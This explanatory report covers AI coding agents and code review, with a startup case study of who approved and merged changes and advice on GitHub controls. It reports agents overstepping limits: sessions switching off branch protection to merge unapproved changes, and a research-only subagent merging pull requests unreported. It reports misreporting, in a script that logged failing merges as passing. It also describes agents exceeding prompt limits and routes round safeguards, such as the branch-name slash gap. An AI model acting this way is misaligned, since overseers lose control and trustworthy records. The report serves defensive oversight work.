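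Both answers can be true, since a change may get both kinds of review. But the manual reviews don't seem very deep. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't keep up, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

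### The argument for ending compulsory human review

If human reviews are often this shallow, they may not add much. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that they no longer add enough, making two main points about quality and a third about cost.

One argument for having agents review pull requests is that they can do everything teams want from a review. They can find defects, enforce a style, explain the code to newcomers and summarise changes, without getting tired. Another is that having agents write and people review can't last. An agent produces hundreds of plausible lines, the tests pass, and careful reading takes too much effort, so the person approves the change. If the team does insist on careful reading, the queue of pull requests grows with every improvement in the agents. A third argument is that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on reviews,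 while the number of bugs that only a person would catch is shrinking.

His proposal is less radical than its title suggests. An independent agent would review each change, and a person would step in when the agent was unsure or the risk was high. He would still require human approval for novel architecture and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. The Claude Code team already does something similar with its risk classifier.

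The evidence supports him on rubber-stamping. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical pull request hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same repositories. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust, but reviewing less closely over time makes it harder for them to tell whether that trust is deserved.

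Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to the quality of an agent's code. GitHub cites a study in which agents' code contained more redundancy than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. Providing an AI review doesn't necessarily correct this misplaced confidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received an AI review found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and were no faster or more confident.

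Agents can be strict reviewers. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted only about 1% of buggy benchmark programs, but they also rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones. At those rates, if ten changes in every hundred were buggy, the agents would catch nearly all ten and wrongly reject another 13 or 14. However, the faults in these programs were deliberately planted, and each task defined what the program should do, which reviewers of real changes often have to work out.

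Monperrus's case is weakest where the writer has misunderstood the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had three GPT models review wrong implementations. Each model accepted 68% to 82% of its own and 37% to 52% of those by other authors. In at least 94% of reviews, the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. The tests made almost no difference, probably because a model that has misread a requirement will write tests with the same mistake.

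Monperrus recognises this danger and recommends several agents, potentially based on different models. The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that this should help, and paddo found that a second model caught serious bugs that Claude had passed. But accepting 37% to 52% of wrong implementations is still a high failure rate. Different models also share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The analysis also found that larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the 60% figure may not apply to code.

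The benefit of review also depends on the models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, perhaps because it had already caught most of the errors a second look could find. Some reviews turned a correct solution into a wrong one.

Two of his claims about agent reviews are too strong. He calls them instantaneous, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes, which is still far less than a day. He also calls them deterministic, meaning that the same change always gets the same review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured an overlap of only 52.2% between the findings of reviews by the same model, so a second run can find different problems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, observed AI reviewers identifying the flaw in a patch and then passing the patch anyway. (Shen develops a product with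 an automated review gate.) A merge gate should therefore depend on the list of findings as well as the reviewer's verdict.

Monperrus's answer on shared knowledge is also incomplete. An agent can explain the purchase-order field to anyone who asks, but only someone who already suspects the tax export will think to ask about it. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, but those would take up part of the time saved.

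On balance, requiring human approval for every routine change adds little safety, particularly when the reviewer has dozens more to review. That doesn't mean agents can replace the person who knows what the change was supposed to do. A team can use that person's time better by having agents check every change and sending people only those where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

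That requires a clear rule for choosing them, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends sorting changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payment logic, permissions or database structure would go to an engineer who owns that area. The purchase-order field adds a column to the billing table, so the finance engineer would still review it, and she should start with the migration.

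## Establishing who approved and merged each change

Suppose the finance engineer's account approves the purchase-order field, and three months later an auditor asks who accepted the change. The company can show an approval with her name, a time and a revision. The auditor will probably assume that she read the change, decided it was good enough and pressed the button. Once agents can use her account, the company needs separate evidence that she did each of these things.

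### Four facts behind one approval

An approval involves four facts: who read the change, who decided to accept it, who submitted the approval, and whose account they used. The account can stay the same even when the other three facts vary.

| What happened | Who read the change | Who decided | Who submitted the approval | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer reviewed it herself | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer's |
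| She read it and told an agent to approve it | Engineer | Engineer | Agent | Engineer's |
| An agent read it, and she accepted the agent's recommendation | Agent | Engineer | Agent | Engineer's |
| An agent read it and approved it under a standing instruction | Agent | Agent | Agent | Engineer's |

GitHub would store the same kind of record in all four cases. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists the record's fields, and none records who made the decision. The record includes the account's type, but an agent using the engineer's login appears as an ordinary user. A review can include a comment explaining what happened, but whoever is using the account writes it, and it can be edited later.

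Even before agents existed, approvals were incomplete records because they didn't show what the reviewer had understood. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) looked for a more complete record in 121 archived documents covering four coding agents, GitHub's controls and the vendors' terms. The terms make users responsible for checking an agent's output, but the documents describe no record that a user has done so. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change. Other readers refuted five of the paper's eight original claims about what the documents leave out, though the version revised afterwards still includes the claim about the missing record.

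Farrag and Saber identify a new situation. Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates a change and records an approval based on its own evaluation, while Cursor's terms make the user responsible for the evaluation. A change can therefore be approved without anyone having read it or made an individual decision about it.

Merges have the same problem. Chung and Hassan found that in public repositories, a log can identify the account that executed a merge without showing who decided to merge. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the platform's records with what the agents were doing at the time.

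### A startup whose agents used people's accounts

Manji made that comparison at Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. Its software extracts figures from borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi AI protects those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had to explain how each change reached the product.

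Manji and two software engineers merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A bot that updates third-party libraries had opened 63 of them. Manji associates 657 of the others with coding agents, 229 because they carried an explicit marker and 428 because they came from his own account, which agents nearly always used to open pull requests. He could check 342 of those 428 against session transcripts and found that an agent had opened 330.

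No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agents used his login, which the paper calls the *lead account*, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' logins. The lead account could open, approve and merge pull requests, and change the branch protection settings.

Under the company's rule, a change could enter main or the production branch only through a pull request that had passed the required check and been approved by an account other than the author's. An engineer's account could approve a change written by Manji's agents, and the lead account could approve a pull request opened by an engineer's account.

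Manji searched his agents' transcripts for approvals and merges and matched them to GitHub's records. He checked a random sample of 30 matches by hand and found one error. The study isn't independent, since he directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. But he reports much that reflects badly on his own process, and he checked every gate result against GitHub.

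### Seventy-one merges approved by an agent session

The approval rule stayed on without interruption from 3 October. By 16 October, the team had merged 263 pull requests into main, not counting the library bot's, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval from the lead account.

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
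|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Lead account | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| Lead account | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

In the intended routine, a project-management session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current revision, and approved the pull request through the lead account. Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and a session submitted each approval.

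The lead account also made 317 of the 332 non-bot merges in those weeks. Manji traced 286 of these to sessions that had issued the merge, run a merge script or switched on automatic merging. One-off agent scripts performed another 24, and he couldn't find what had triggered the remaining 7.

In each of the 57 merges with agent markers, one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's history shows an engineer proposing the change and the technical lead accepting it.

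Manji decided on some of the 71 changes himself and had a session relay his decisions. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the code adversarially. He kept no record of which were which, so the number of changes that entered main without a human decision could be close to zero or close to 71.

The other 192 merges aren't a reliable human-reviewed group either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reports that agents draft the reviews that go out under the engineer's name. The 71 are the merges where he could establish that an agent submitted the only valid approval, and there may have been more.

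When something goes wrong, the company needs to know who approved the change. Suppose the purchase-order field prints the wrong number. If the finance engineer approved the change herself, the company should find out what she missed. If an agent approved it using her account, the company should ask whether agents ought to approve billing changes at all. A record showing only that her account approved the change isn't enough to tell which happened.

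### The core gate property

Although a team can't recover an unrecorded decision, it can check whether the approval and the tests came before the merge and applied to the right version. Manji calls this the *core gate property*. A merge has it if both of these are true:

- An account other than the author's approved the head revision before the merge. This was the reviewer's latest review before the merge, and it was never dismissed.
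- The required check started, finished and passed on the head revision before the merge.

Manji's algorithm works this out for one pull request at a time:

1. Find the pull request's author, head revision and merge time.
2. List the approvals that other accounts submitted before the merge, leaving out dismissed ones. The approval condition holds if any of them names the head revision.
3. List the runs of the required check on the head revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the check condition fails.
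4. Otherwise, take the run that started last. The check condition holds if it succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. The merge has the core gate property if both conditions hold.

The third step needs every run of the check, but GitHub returns only the latest by default. Suppose a test fails, someone merges the change anyway, and the same test passes when it runs again the next day. The latest result would make the merge look sound, even though the only result available at the time was a failure.

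The algorithm as printed leaves out part of the definition. It accepts any approval of the head revision, even if the same reviewer later asked for changes to that revision. A team that copies it should add a step to exclude those approvals.

Branch protection should already enforce both conditions, but recomputing them also covers merges made while protection was off and branches that never had any. Bashi AI had run the check once, but a team could run it on a schedule, since Manji needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to cover all 786 pull requests.

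The core gate property deliberately leaves out two of Bashi AI's other protection rules, which concerned unresolved review comments and whether a branch contained the latest main. Having the property also doesn't show that a person was involved, since all 71 merges whose only approval was submitted by an agent have it.

### The same check on two pull requests

A team can split a large change into *stacked pull requests*, a chain in which each pull request after the first merges into the branch of the one before it. At Bashi AI, agents built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight. Only the bottom one, #1337, would merge directly into main.

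On 14 October, one engineer's account approved all eight pull requests between 17:05 and 17:15 UTC, with a written review of each. The orchestrator then used the lead account to merge the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below and so changed its head revision. By the time the orchestrator reached that pull request, its approval applied to an older version.

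| | #1343 | #1337 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A working branch | Main |
| Approval | Between 17:05 and 17:15, on an earlier revision | 17:51:59, on the head revision |
| First required check on the head revision | Started at 17:26:08 | Started at 18:06:05, passed at 18:06:30 |
| Merge | 17:17:06 | 18:06:44 |
| Core gate property | No | Yes |

The orchestrator merged #1344 into #1343's branch at 17:16:56, which changed #1343's head revision. Ten seconds later, it merged #1343. The engineer had approved the earlier revision, so the approval condition fails. The first test run on the new head started nine minutes after the merge, so the check condition fails too, even though that run eventually passed.

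The lower pull requests in the stack changed in the same way, and #1337 ended up with a new head revision containing the whole redesign. Because #1337 was going into main, branch protection cancelled its earlier approval. The engineer's account approved the new revision, the required check passed, and the merge followed 14 seconds later, so both conditions hold. The check took only 25 seconds because it was a summary job that starts after the tests have finished.

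Of the seven upper pull requests, only the top one had the core gate property, because nothing had changed its head. The other six didn't break Bashi AI's rule, which covers only main and production. It's reasonable to combine a stack on working branches, then review and test the result before it enters main. The company had intended its stacks to work this way.

The history is still misleading because it shows the technical lead merging seven pull requests, although an agent planned and carried out the merges and six of the pull requests had approvals for older versions. The approval of #1337 covers 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and GitHub can't show whether the engineer who approved it read the combined change closely or relied on the reviews of its parts.

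### Where the evidence was missing

Manji applied the algorithm to all 723 merges that didn't come from the library bot. He divided them into three periods by how strictly the company enforced the approval rule.

| Period | Merges | Approval on the head revision | Passing check on the head revision | Core gate property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26.3%) |
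| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69.5%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (97.8%) |

During setup, the tests nearly always passed before the merge, but 264 merges had no earlier approval from another account. Another 22 had an approval for an older revision. Manji doesn't count these merges as violations because administrators could still merge without approval and the company hadn't yet adopted the rule it plans to show its auditor.

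In the enforced period, all 263 merges into main and all three releases into production had the property. The six exceptions were the pull requests in the stack. This is a good result for branch protection, but the period lasted only two weeks, so it can't show whether the team would leave protection on during its next emergency.

One such emergency occurred during the transition period, when the team was dealing with a security problem. Agents' scripts suspended protection before individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards, which the team recorded as an emergency change. The day before the emergency change began, another script had suspended the approval requirement for ten seconds and merged one pull request.

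Of the 18 merges without the property in that period, 16 went into main, one into production, and one into a working branch that the rule didn't cover. The team approved 13 of the 17 merges into main and production afterwards and never approved the other four.

Agents had also changed the settings during setup. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its subagents merged nine pull requests, none of which had an approval, before restoring it.

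GitHub displays only the current settings, so anyone who checked them afterwards would have found protection switched on. Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't give Manji access to the audit log through the API, so he reconstructed the earlier settings from the company's change log and the agents' transcripts. These records would miss a change that someone made on the website. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch during the transition matches a suspension of protection in the transcripts, and every protection change he found came from an agent session.

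In *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends alerting all administrators whenever someone changes a repository's rules. The alerts would leave a record even if the rules were suspended for only ten seconds. ISACA also recommends reviewing the repository log monthly or quarterly for unauthorised merges. Bashi AI was merging about 129 pull requests a week by October, so a quarterly review would cover more than 1,600 and would probably need software to do the first pass.

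On 1 October, a script falsely recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. After someone reran a failed job, the script had relied on a combined status instead of looking up the required check on the head revision. Protection was off at the time, so nothing else stopped the merges.

The failing test depended on the date and was failing on main too, so the new code may not have caused these failures. But the company's change log listed all four merges as "green", so an auditor who read only the log would have found nothing wrong. Manji found the discrepancy by going back to the original test results, and the script now checks those directly.

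Outdated approvals can also mislead anyone who counts them from an export. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because their head revisions had changed. A reviewer approved the final revision before the merge on 83 of them. The exception was the production release during the security emergency, which an account approved five hours late. An export can exclude old approvals on protected branches, where GitHub marks them as dismissed, but the six outdated approvals on the stack's unprotected working branches still look valid.

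The core gate property can't show whether an agent had permission to merge. On 19 August, a subagent merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another, although its instructions explicitly limited it to research and a report. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the subagent's report. The current gate would block an unapproved merge into main, but a session can still merge a pull request against its instructions if that pull request already has its approval and passing check.

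Bashi AI responded to mistakes like this by writing standing corrections for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. A technical mechanism fully enforced only three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were just written instructions.

### What the two engineers read

To understand the engineers' approvals, Manji privately asked each of them (E1 and E2 in the paper) about their reviews. Their answers are useful examples, but two people can't represent reviewers in general, and they may have held back criticism because Manji is their manager.

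Neither E1 nor E2 fully agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. E1 rated the statement 3 out of 5 and E2 rated it 4. E1 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

E1's agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 checks their findings, reads the exact text of the review, and decides whether to block the change and what needs a follow-up. E1 leaves the line-by-line reading, test results and routine confirmations to the agents and automated checks. E2 concentrates on the tests an agent wrote and on whether the code is needlessly complicated.

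So for one of E1's approvals, an agent may have read the change and a person may have decided to approve it. Manji couldn't establish who submitted the approval, because he had no transcripts from E1's machine. E1's checking gives the approval more weight than one from an unsupervised agent, but a person who starts from an agent's findings may overlook whatever the agent missed.

The engineers also couldn't always tell who had prepared the work they were reviewing. When asked whether they knew if a pull request came from a colleague or from an agent using that colleague's account, E1 answered 2 out of 5 and E2 answered 3. E1 looked for clues such as a "(via Claude)" tag, but said knowing wouldn't change the review.

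Both found reviews most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E2 gave boundary values as an example. In one pull request, E1 found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on E1's machine. The team fixed it before merging. E1 saw little value in re-approving an unchanged diff after a branch update, but said that doing so took almost no effort.

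Of the 360 approvals that remained valid in the last two periods, 259 came from the engineers' accounts. On days when a reviewer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. The time spent on each may have ranged from a few seconds to an hour.

E1 also approved two pull requests on 16 October on the condition that each got a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The team was tracking the fix as a separate issue. GitHub recorded both approvals as ordinary ones. The lead account merged both pull requests before anyone had met the condition, and E1 later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

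These merges happened just after the study's cutoff, so they aren't in its totals. In both cases E1 had decided to accept the change only with the fix, but the gate counted the approval regardless of its text. If the finance engineer wants the purchase-order migration to be reversible before it is merged, she should request changes and approve the pull request once the author has made them.

### What an auditor can conclude

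SOC 2 audits use the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. The criteria cover security and four related areas, such as confidentiality and privacy. Under CC8.1, the criterion for managing changes, the company chooses which controls to offer as evidence.

METR's published audit report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), describes those controls for the platform on which the nonprofit tests AI models. METR requires changes to be authorised, documented, tested, reviewed and approved before they enter production. Only authorised personnel may move them there, and only "individuals separate from those making the change" may approve them.

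METR's auditor concluded that its controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. This was a Type 1 report, which examines the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period. Even then, an auditor who sampled approvals and treated each account as a separate person could miss what happened at Bashi AI.

CC8.1 doesn't specifically require a second person, but auditors have reasons to look for one. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, says the AICPA's revised guidance makes it critical that nobody can approve or test their own work. If one agent writes a change through an engineer's account and another approves it through the lead's, the separate accounts don't show that two people took part or that the two agents would make different mistakes.

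Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that Bashi AI deployed. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production, and he thinks an auditor would attribute their approvals to him. The six stack merges would fall outside the sample because they went only into working branches. The merges during the security emergency would probably fall under the emergency-change provisions, which treat late approval under a recorded procedure differently from no approval.

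These are Manji's expectations, and no auditor has yet assessed the evidence. He plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description that Bashi AI gives its auditor. He also proposes keeping a record that a person with authority made each decision. An agent shouldn't be able to write that record, or it could report a human decision that never happened. The record could be an approval from an account that no agent can use.

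Other companies make it clearer when an agent has approved something. Clinton reports that Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and that people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. The log makes clear that an agent gave the approval, though the logged reasoning doesn't prove that the approval was right. GitHub separates Copilot's opinion from its approval. In every review, Copilot states whether the change seems ready, but that statement alone doesn't count towards the merge requirements.

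There is no settled standard for linking an agent's actions to a person's decision. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They ask how organisations can tell agents' identities from people's and trace an agent's actions back to human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. The public could respond until April 2026.

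Bashi AI hadn't put its own solution in place when Manji finished the study. Three days after the cutoff, its agents were still using the lead account, though the company planned to give them a separate identity before the auditor tested its controls.

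## Setting rules that keep an agent from skipping a stage

A team can tell an agent never to merge without approval, or configure the repository to reject unapproved merges. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) distinguishes three modes of enforcement by what the agent can ignore.

*Persuasion* relies on instructions. For example, Superpowers, an open-source method for coding agents, has a strongly worded rule that the agent must write a test before the code. But the agent can edit the tests, and a language model decides which step comes next. Such instructions can improve an agent's behaviour considerably, but an agent that can't get a test to pass may still break them.

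With *front-loaded structure*, developers put their effort into the spec and the plan, then largely trust the agent to carry them out. Hartman's example is GitHub's Spec Kit, which checks plans against lists of requirements but includes tests only if the developer asks for them. Nothing in the toolkit stops the agent from departing from the plan once it starts coding.

The third mode relies on *controls the agent cannot edit*. Hartman, who works at Databricks, built Consort this way. An ordinary program decides which step comes next, and work waits at each gate until a person approves it. Consort locks the approved tests while the agent writes the code, and records a pass only after they succeed on a temporary copy of the real database. On the billing form, the agent couldn't delete the trailing-space test or report a pass without running it. The copy would also contain years of real invoices,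 so it might expose a migration that works only on tidy test data.

Hartman compared the designs of Consort and four other frameworks but didn't run them on the same tasks. One of the four, BMAD, gained a program-run orchestrator and enforced gates while Hartman was revising the paper, so those features are no longer unique to Consort. It's not yet known whether such controls lead to better code. Hartman has published a hypothesis and a plan for an experiment, but no results.

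A single workflow can mix the modes. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, read-only tools actually restricted the reviewer, while the orchestrator judged its own checks. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026) describes a clearer division, in which agents may change the files they are working on but not the files that control the process. A team can sort its own rules by asking what would happen if an agent ignored each one.

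### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares limits that agents could ignore with limits they couldn't. Agents translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++ in fourteen runs, all starting from the same commit. In eleven of the runs, one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, for at most five rounds. Eight of these used CodeScribe, which counts an agent's steps and tool calls and refuses any beyond the limit. The other three used Claude Code, with the limits written in the prompt.

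The Claude Code agents frequently exceeded their limits, and one took 67 steps in a phase that allowed 30. No phase in CodeScribe exceeded its limit, but its design guarantees that. The Claude Code overruns are more informative because they show that the agents didn't reliably stay within a limit stated as a plain number in the prompt, even on an ordinary task.

The effect on cost is less clear.

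| Limits | Model | Runs | Files finished per run | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In code | Opus 5 | 3 | 12–15 | $0.95–$1.07 |
| In the prompt | Opus 5 | 2 | 13–15 | $1.18–$1.88 |
| In code | Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | $1.94–$2.09 |
| In the prompt | Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 |

Opus cost less with enforced limits, but Sonnet cost more. Sonnet made many more tool calls in CodeScribe, partly because it had to retry when the software repeatedly rejected its commands. The two products also manage the model's context differently, so the limits probably don't fully explain either cost difference.

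Enforced limits can also have gaps. When CodeScribe blocked a text-processing command, the agent did the same job with a line of Python, which was on the list of allowed programs. This was harmless, but allowing a general-purpose programming language leaves an agent free to do a great deal.

Dhruv and colleagues also kept agents from getting too far ahead of their reviewers. The agents translated files in groups, and a script blocked new groups while three finished groups were waiting for approval or any waiting group contained a failed file. Approvals were recorded in a file that only people were supposed to edit. CodeScribe protected such files, but Claude Code's agents were only told not to edit them. A software team could similarly limit how many of its agents' pull requests await review at once.

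### Accounts, owners and settings

On GitHub, the rules can treat agents differently from people only if the agents have their own accounts. A team can give each agent role a GitHub App, a software identity with its own permissions. An approval from the orchestrator then appears under the orchestrator's name, which would have made the 71 agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI easy to find. Setting up the accounts takes some time but doesn't delay individual changes. Manji recommends separate accounts but hasn't tried them. He cites another project that gave its agent a separate account in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

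Giving agents separate accounts doesn't stop them from approving changes, because the GitHub permission to open pull requests also allows reviews. Separate accounts also do little good if agents can still use people's logins. For example, agents running on a machine that holds the technical lead's access token can act as the lead.

The team also needs a rule about whose approvals count. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owner file and requiring an owner's approval. Agents can still review changes, but their approvals won't satisfy the requirement.

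GitHub reads the code-owner file from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so an agent can't avoid the finance engineer's review by removing the engineer from the list in the same pull request. Once that change merges, however, the weaker list applies to later pull requests, so Qodo's *CODEOWNERS file* gives the file an owner too. Any account with write access can approve changes to files that have no owner. A first line that assigns every file to people prevents this.

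A change can wait a long time because only a few people can approve it. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour during setup to 21.7 hours once the team began working under its approval rule. The team also began merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and had a backlog to clear, so the rule may explain only part of the increase. Listing two owners for each file should shorten the wait, because either can approve.

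Agents at Bashi AI had also switched off the rules meant to constrain them. According to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, only administrators and people with a special role can edit these rules, so agents should have write access at most. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rules to administrators. An administrator can still turn the rules off, so the team also needs the kind of alert that ISACA recommends. Datadog's *GitHub review settings altered to skip review after PR push* describes a ready-made alert for two of the settings.

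GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss a review that requests changes, for example when the finance engineer who wrote it is on holiday. An agent with write access could do this too, so the team should restrict dismissals to particular people. These restrictions don't delay ordinary changes, but in an emergency the team has to find an administrator.

### Keeping an approval attached to the code

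The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that outdated approvals should be dismissed mainly because a developer can otherwise get harmless code approved and add something dangerous just before the merge. An agent might innocently bypass review in the same way by pushing one more improvement to the billing form after the finance engineer has approved it.

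GitHub saves the diff when a pull request is approved and cancels the approval if the diff later changes. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes changes that closed some ways around this. Before then, a person could create a merge locally, include unreviewed changes and push the result to a protected branch. GitHub could also combine approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit.

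During the gated weeks at Bashi AI, a quarter of pull requests had at least one approval dismissed. Of the 106 dismissed approvals, 29 followed an update that brought in the latest main, 51 followed a rewrite of the branch's history, and 26 followed ordinary new commits. Updates from main and history rewrites may leave the author's own changes untouched, so the reviewer often has little to reread, but the pull request still has to wait for her to approve it again. Agents can avoid some of these dismissals by not rewriting a branch's history after someone has approved it.

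Dismissing stale approvals leaves a gap when a person edits an agent's pull request. Suppose the platform engineer adds a commit to the agent's branch and then approves the pull request. The approval counts because the agent's account is the author, but nobody else has reviewed the engineer's commit. GitHub's setting "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push" would not count this approval, because someone other than the last person to push must approve.

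This setting can cause delays in a small team, where the person who pushed last may be the only reviewer available. It's also unclear whether GitHub counts a routine update from main as a push that needs review. At Bashi AI, the lead account had made such an update before some of the 71 merges, and Manji hasn't tested how GitHub would have treated it. Merge tools from other companies may not follow the rule. Mergify's tool only began to apply it automatically in June 2026, according to the company's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026).

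### Checks, queues and working branches

A required check blocks a merge when the tests fail on the latest commit, but GitHub also accepts a skipped or neutral result. Any person or program with write access can set a check's result, so an agent with that access could mark failing tests as passed. To prevent this, an administrator can require the result to come from a specific app, such as the one that runs the tests.

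Scripts that merge changes should read the same check on the same revision. Bashi AI's script has done this since it falsely recorded four merges as passing. It also names that revision in the merge command, so the merge fails if someone pushes in the meantime. An agent can still weaken a test or edit the workflow file that runs it, so tests and workflow files both need human owners. Waiting for the check delays a merge by the length of the test run, which appears to have been about ten minutes at Bashi AI.

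A *merge queue*, like the one the Claude Code team uses, catches changes that work separately but fail together. On GitHub, it tests each approved pull request on top of the latest main and any changes ahead of it in the queue. This adds a test run to each merge, but authors no longer have to update their branches first. At Bashi AI, a queue might have prevented most of the 29 dismissals caused by updates. The company had prepared its tests for one but hadn't turned it on when Manji finished writing.

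These rules apply only to branches the team protects. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven stacked pull requests in 58 seconds because the rules didn't cover working branches. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) describes a less demanding rule for such branches that requires a pull request and passing checks but no approval. The team can then review the combined change once, before it enters main.

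With that rule, merging Bashi AI's stack would have taken about an hour, since six of the seven merges would have had to wait for a new test run. The rule would also slow down small fixes, because agents couldn't push directly to the protected branches. A reasonable compromise is to protect only the branches that collect finished pieces and leave each agent's own branch unprotected. The pattern `integration/*` covers `integration/redesign` but not `integration/redesign/form`, so an agent could avoid the rule by using a branch name with a second slash.

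### When Copilot writes or approves the change

If the finance engineer asks GitHub's own agent, Copilot, to add the purchase-order field, GitHub doesn't count her approval toward the number the pull request needs. Otherwise she could request a change and approve it alone, because the pull request's author would be Copilot. A team that runs its own agents under separate accounts has the same problem and would have to enforce a similar rule itself.

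By default, GitHub doesn't run a repository's workflows, including its tests, on code that Copilot pushes until a person has inspected the changes and allowed the run, since a workflow may have access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step. Teams get test results sooner, but code that no person has seen may run with access to secrets. It's safer to turn this setting on only if the tests run without secrets.

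Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's approvals count, and they can limit this to certain file paths. The feature is in public preview. GitHub's documentation doesn't explain whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change, so a team should test this before relying on either rule.

There is a good case for letting Copilot approve changes to help pages. A spelling correction shouldn't have to wait a day, and a person who approves dozens of them probably isn't reading closely. GitHub says a typical Copilot review takes under 30 seconds and estimates its cost at $0.05 to $5, depending on the level of effort. Mistakes on a help page are usually easy to reverse. The approval also appears under Copilot's name, so nobody will mistake it for a person's.

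The main argument against it is that a file's location is a rough guide to its risk. A help page that gives customers the wrong refund terms could cost more than a bug in the billing form. Copilot doesn't review some types of file, including lists of the outside packages a program uses, so an approval may not cover everything in the pull request. It also reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so whoever wrote the change can rewrite them. GitHub recommends adding a human review.

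Copilot's approval is reasonable for plain text that a team can quickly correct, provided people own the instruction files and regularly read a sample of the approved changes. It isn't enough for configuration, package lists or anything that runs. For Copilot's approval to be enough on the help pages, the team can't require a human code owner's approval there, but then an approval from any of the team's own agents with write access would also be enough.

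### Two people and signed records

SLSA's highest source level is stricter than the code-owner rule because it requires two trusted people to agree to the final revision. If an agent wrote the purchase-order field under its own account, the finance engineer's approval would count as only one of the two, and the team would need a second human approval.

Setting GitHub's required number of approvals to two doesn't guarantee that two people review a change. One owner's approval satisfies the code-owner rule, and an agent with write access could supply the other approval. The team could add a required check that counts approvals from a list of people. A second human review adds another wait, so a small team might reserve it for changes to payments, permissions and the protection rules.

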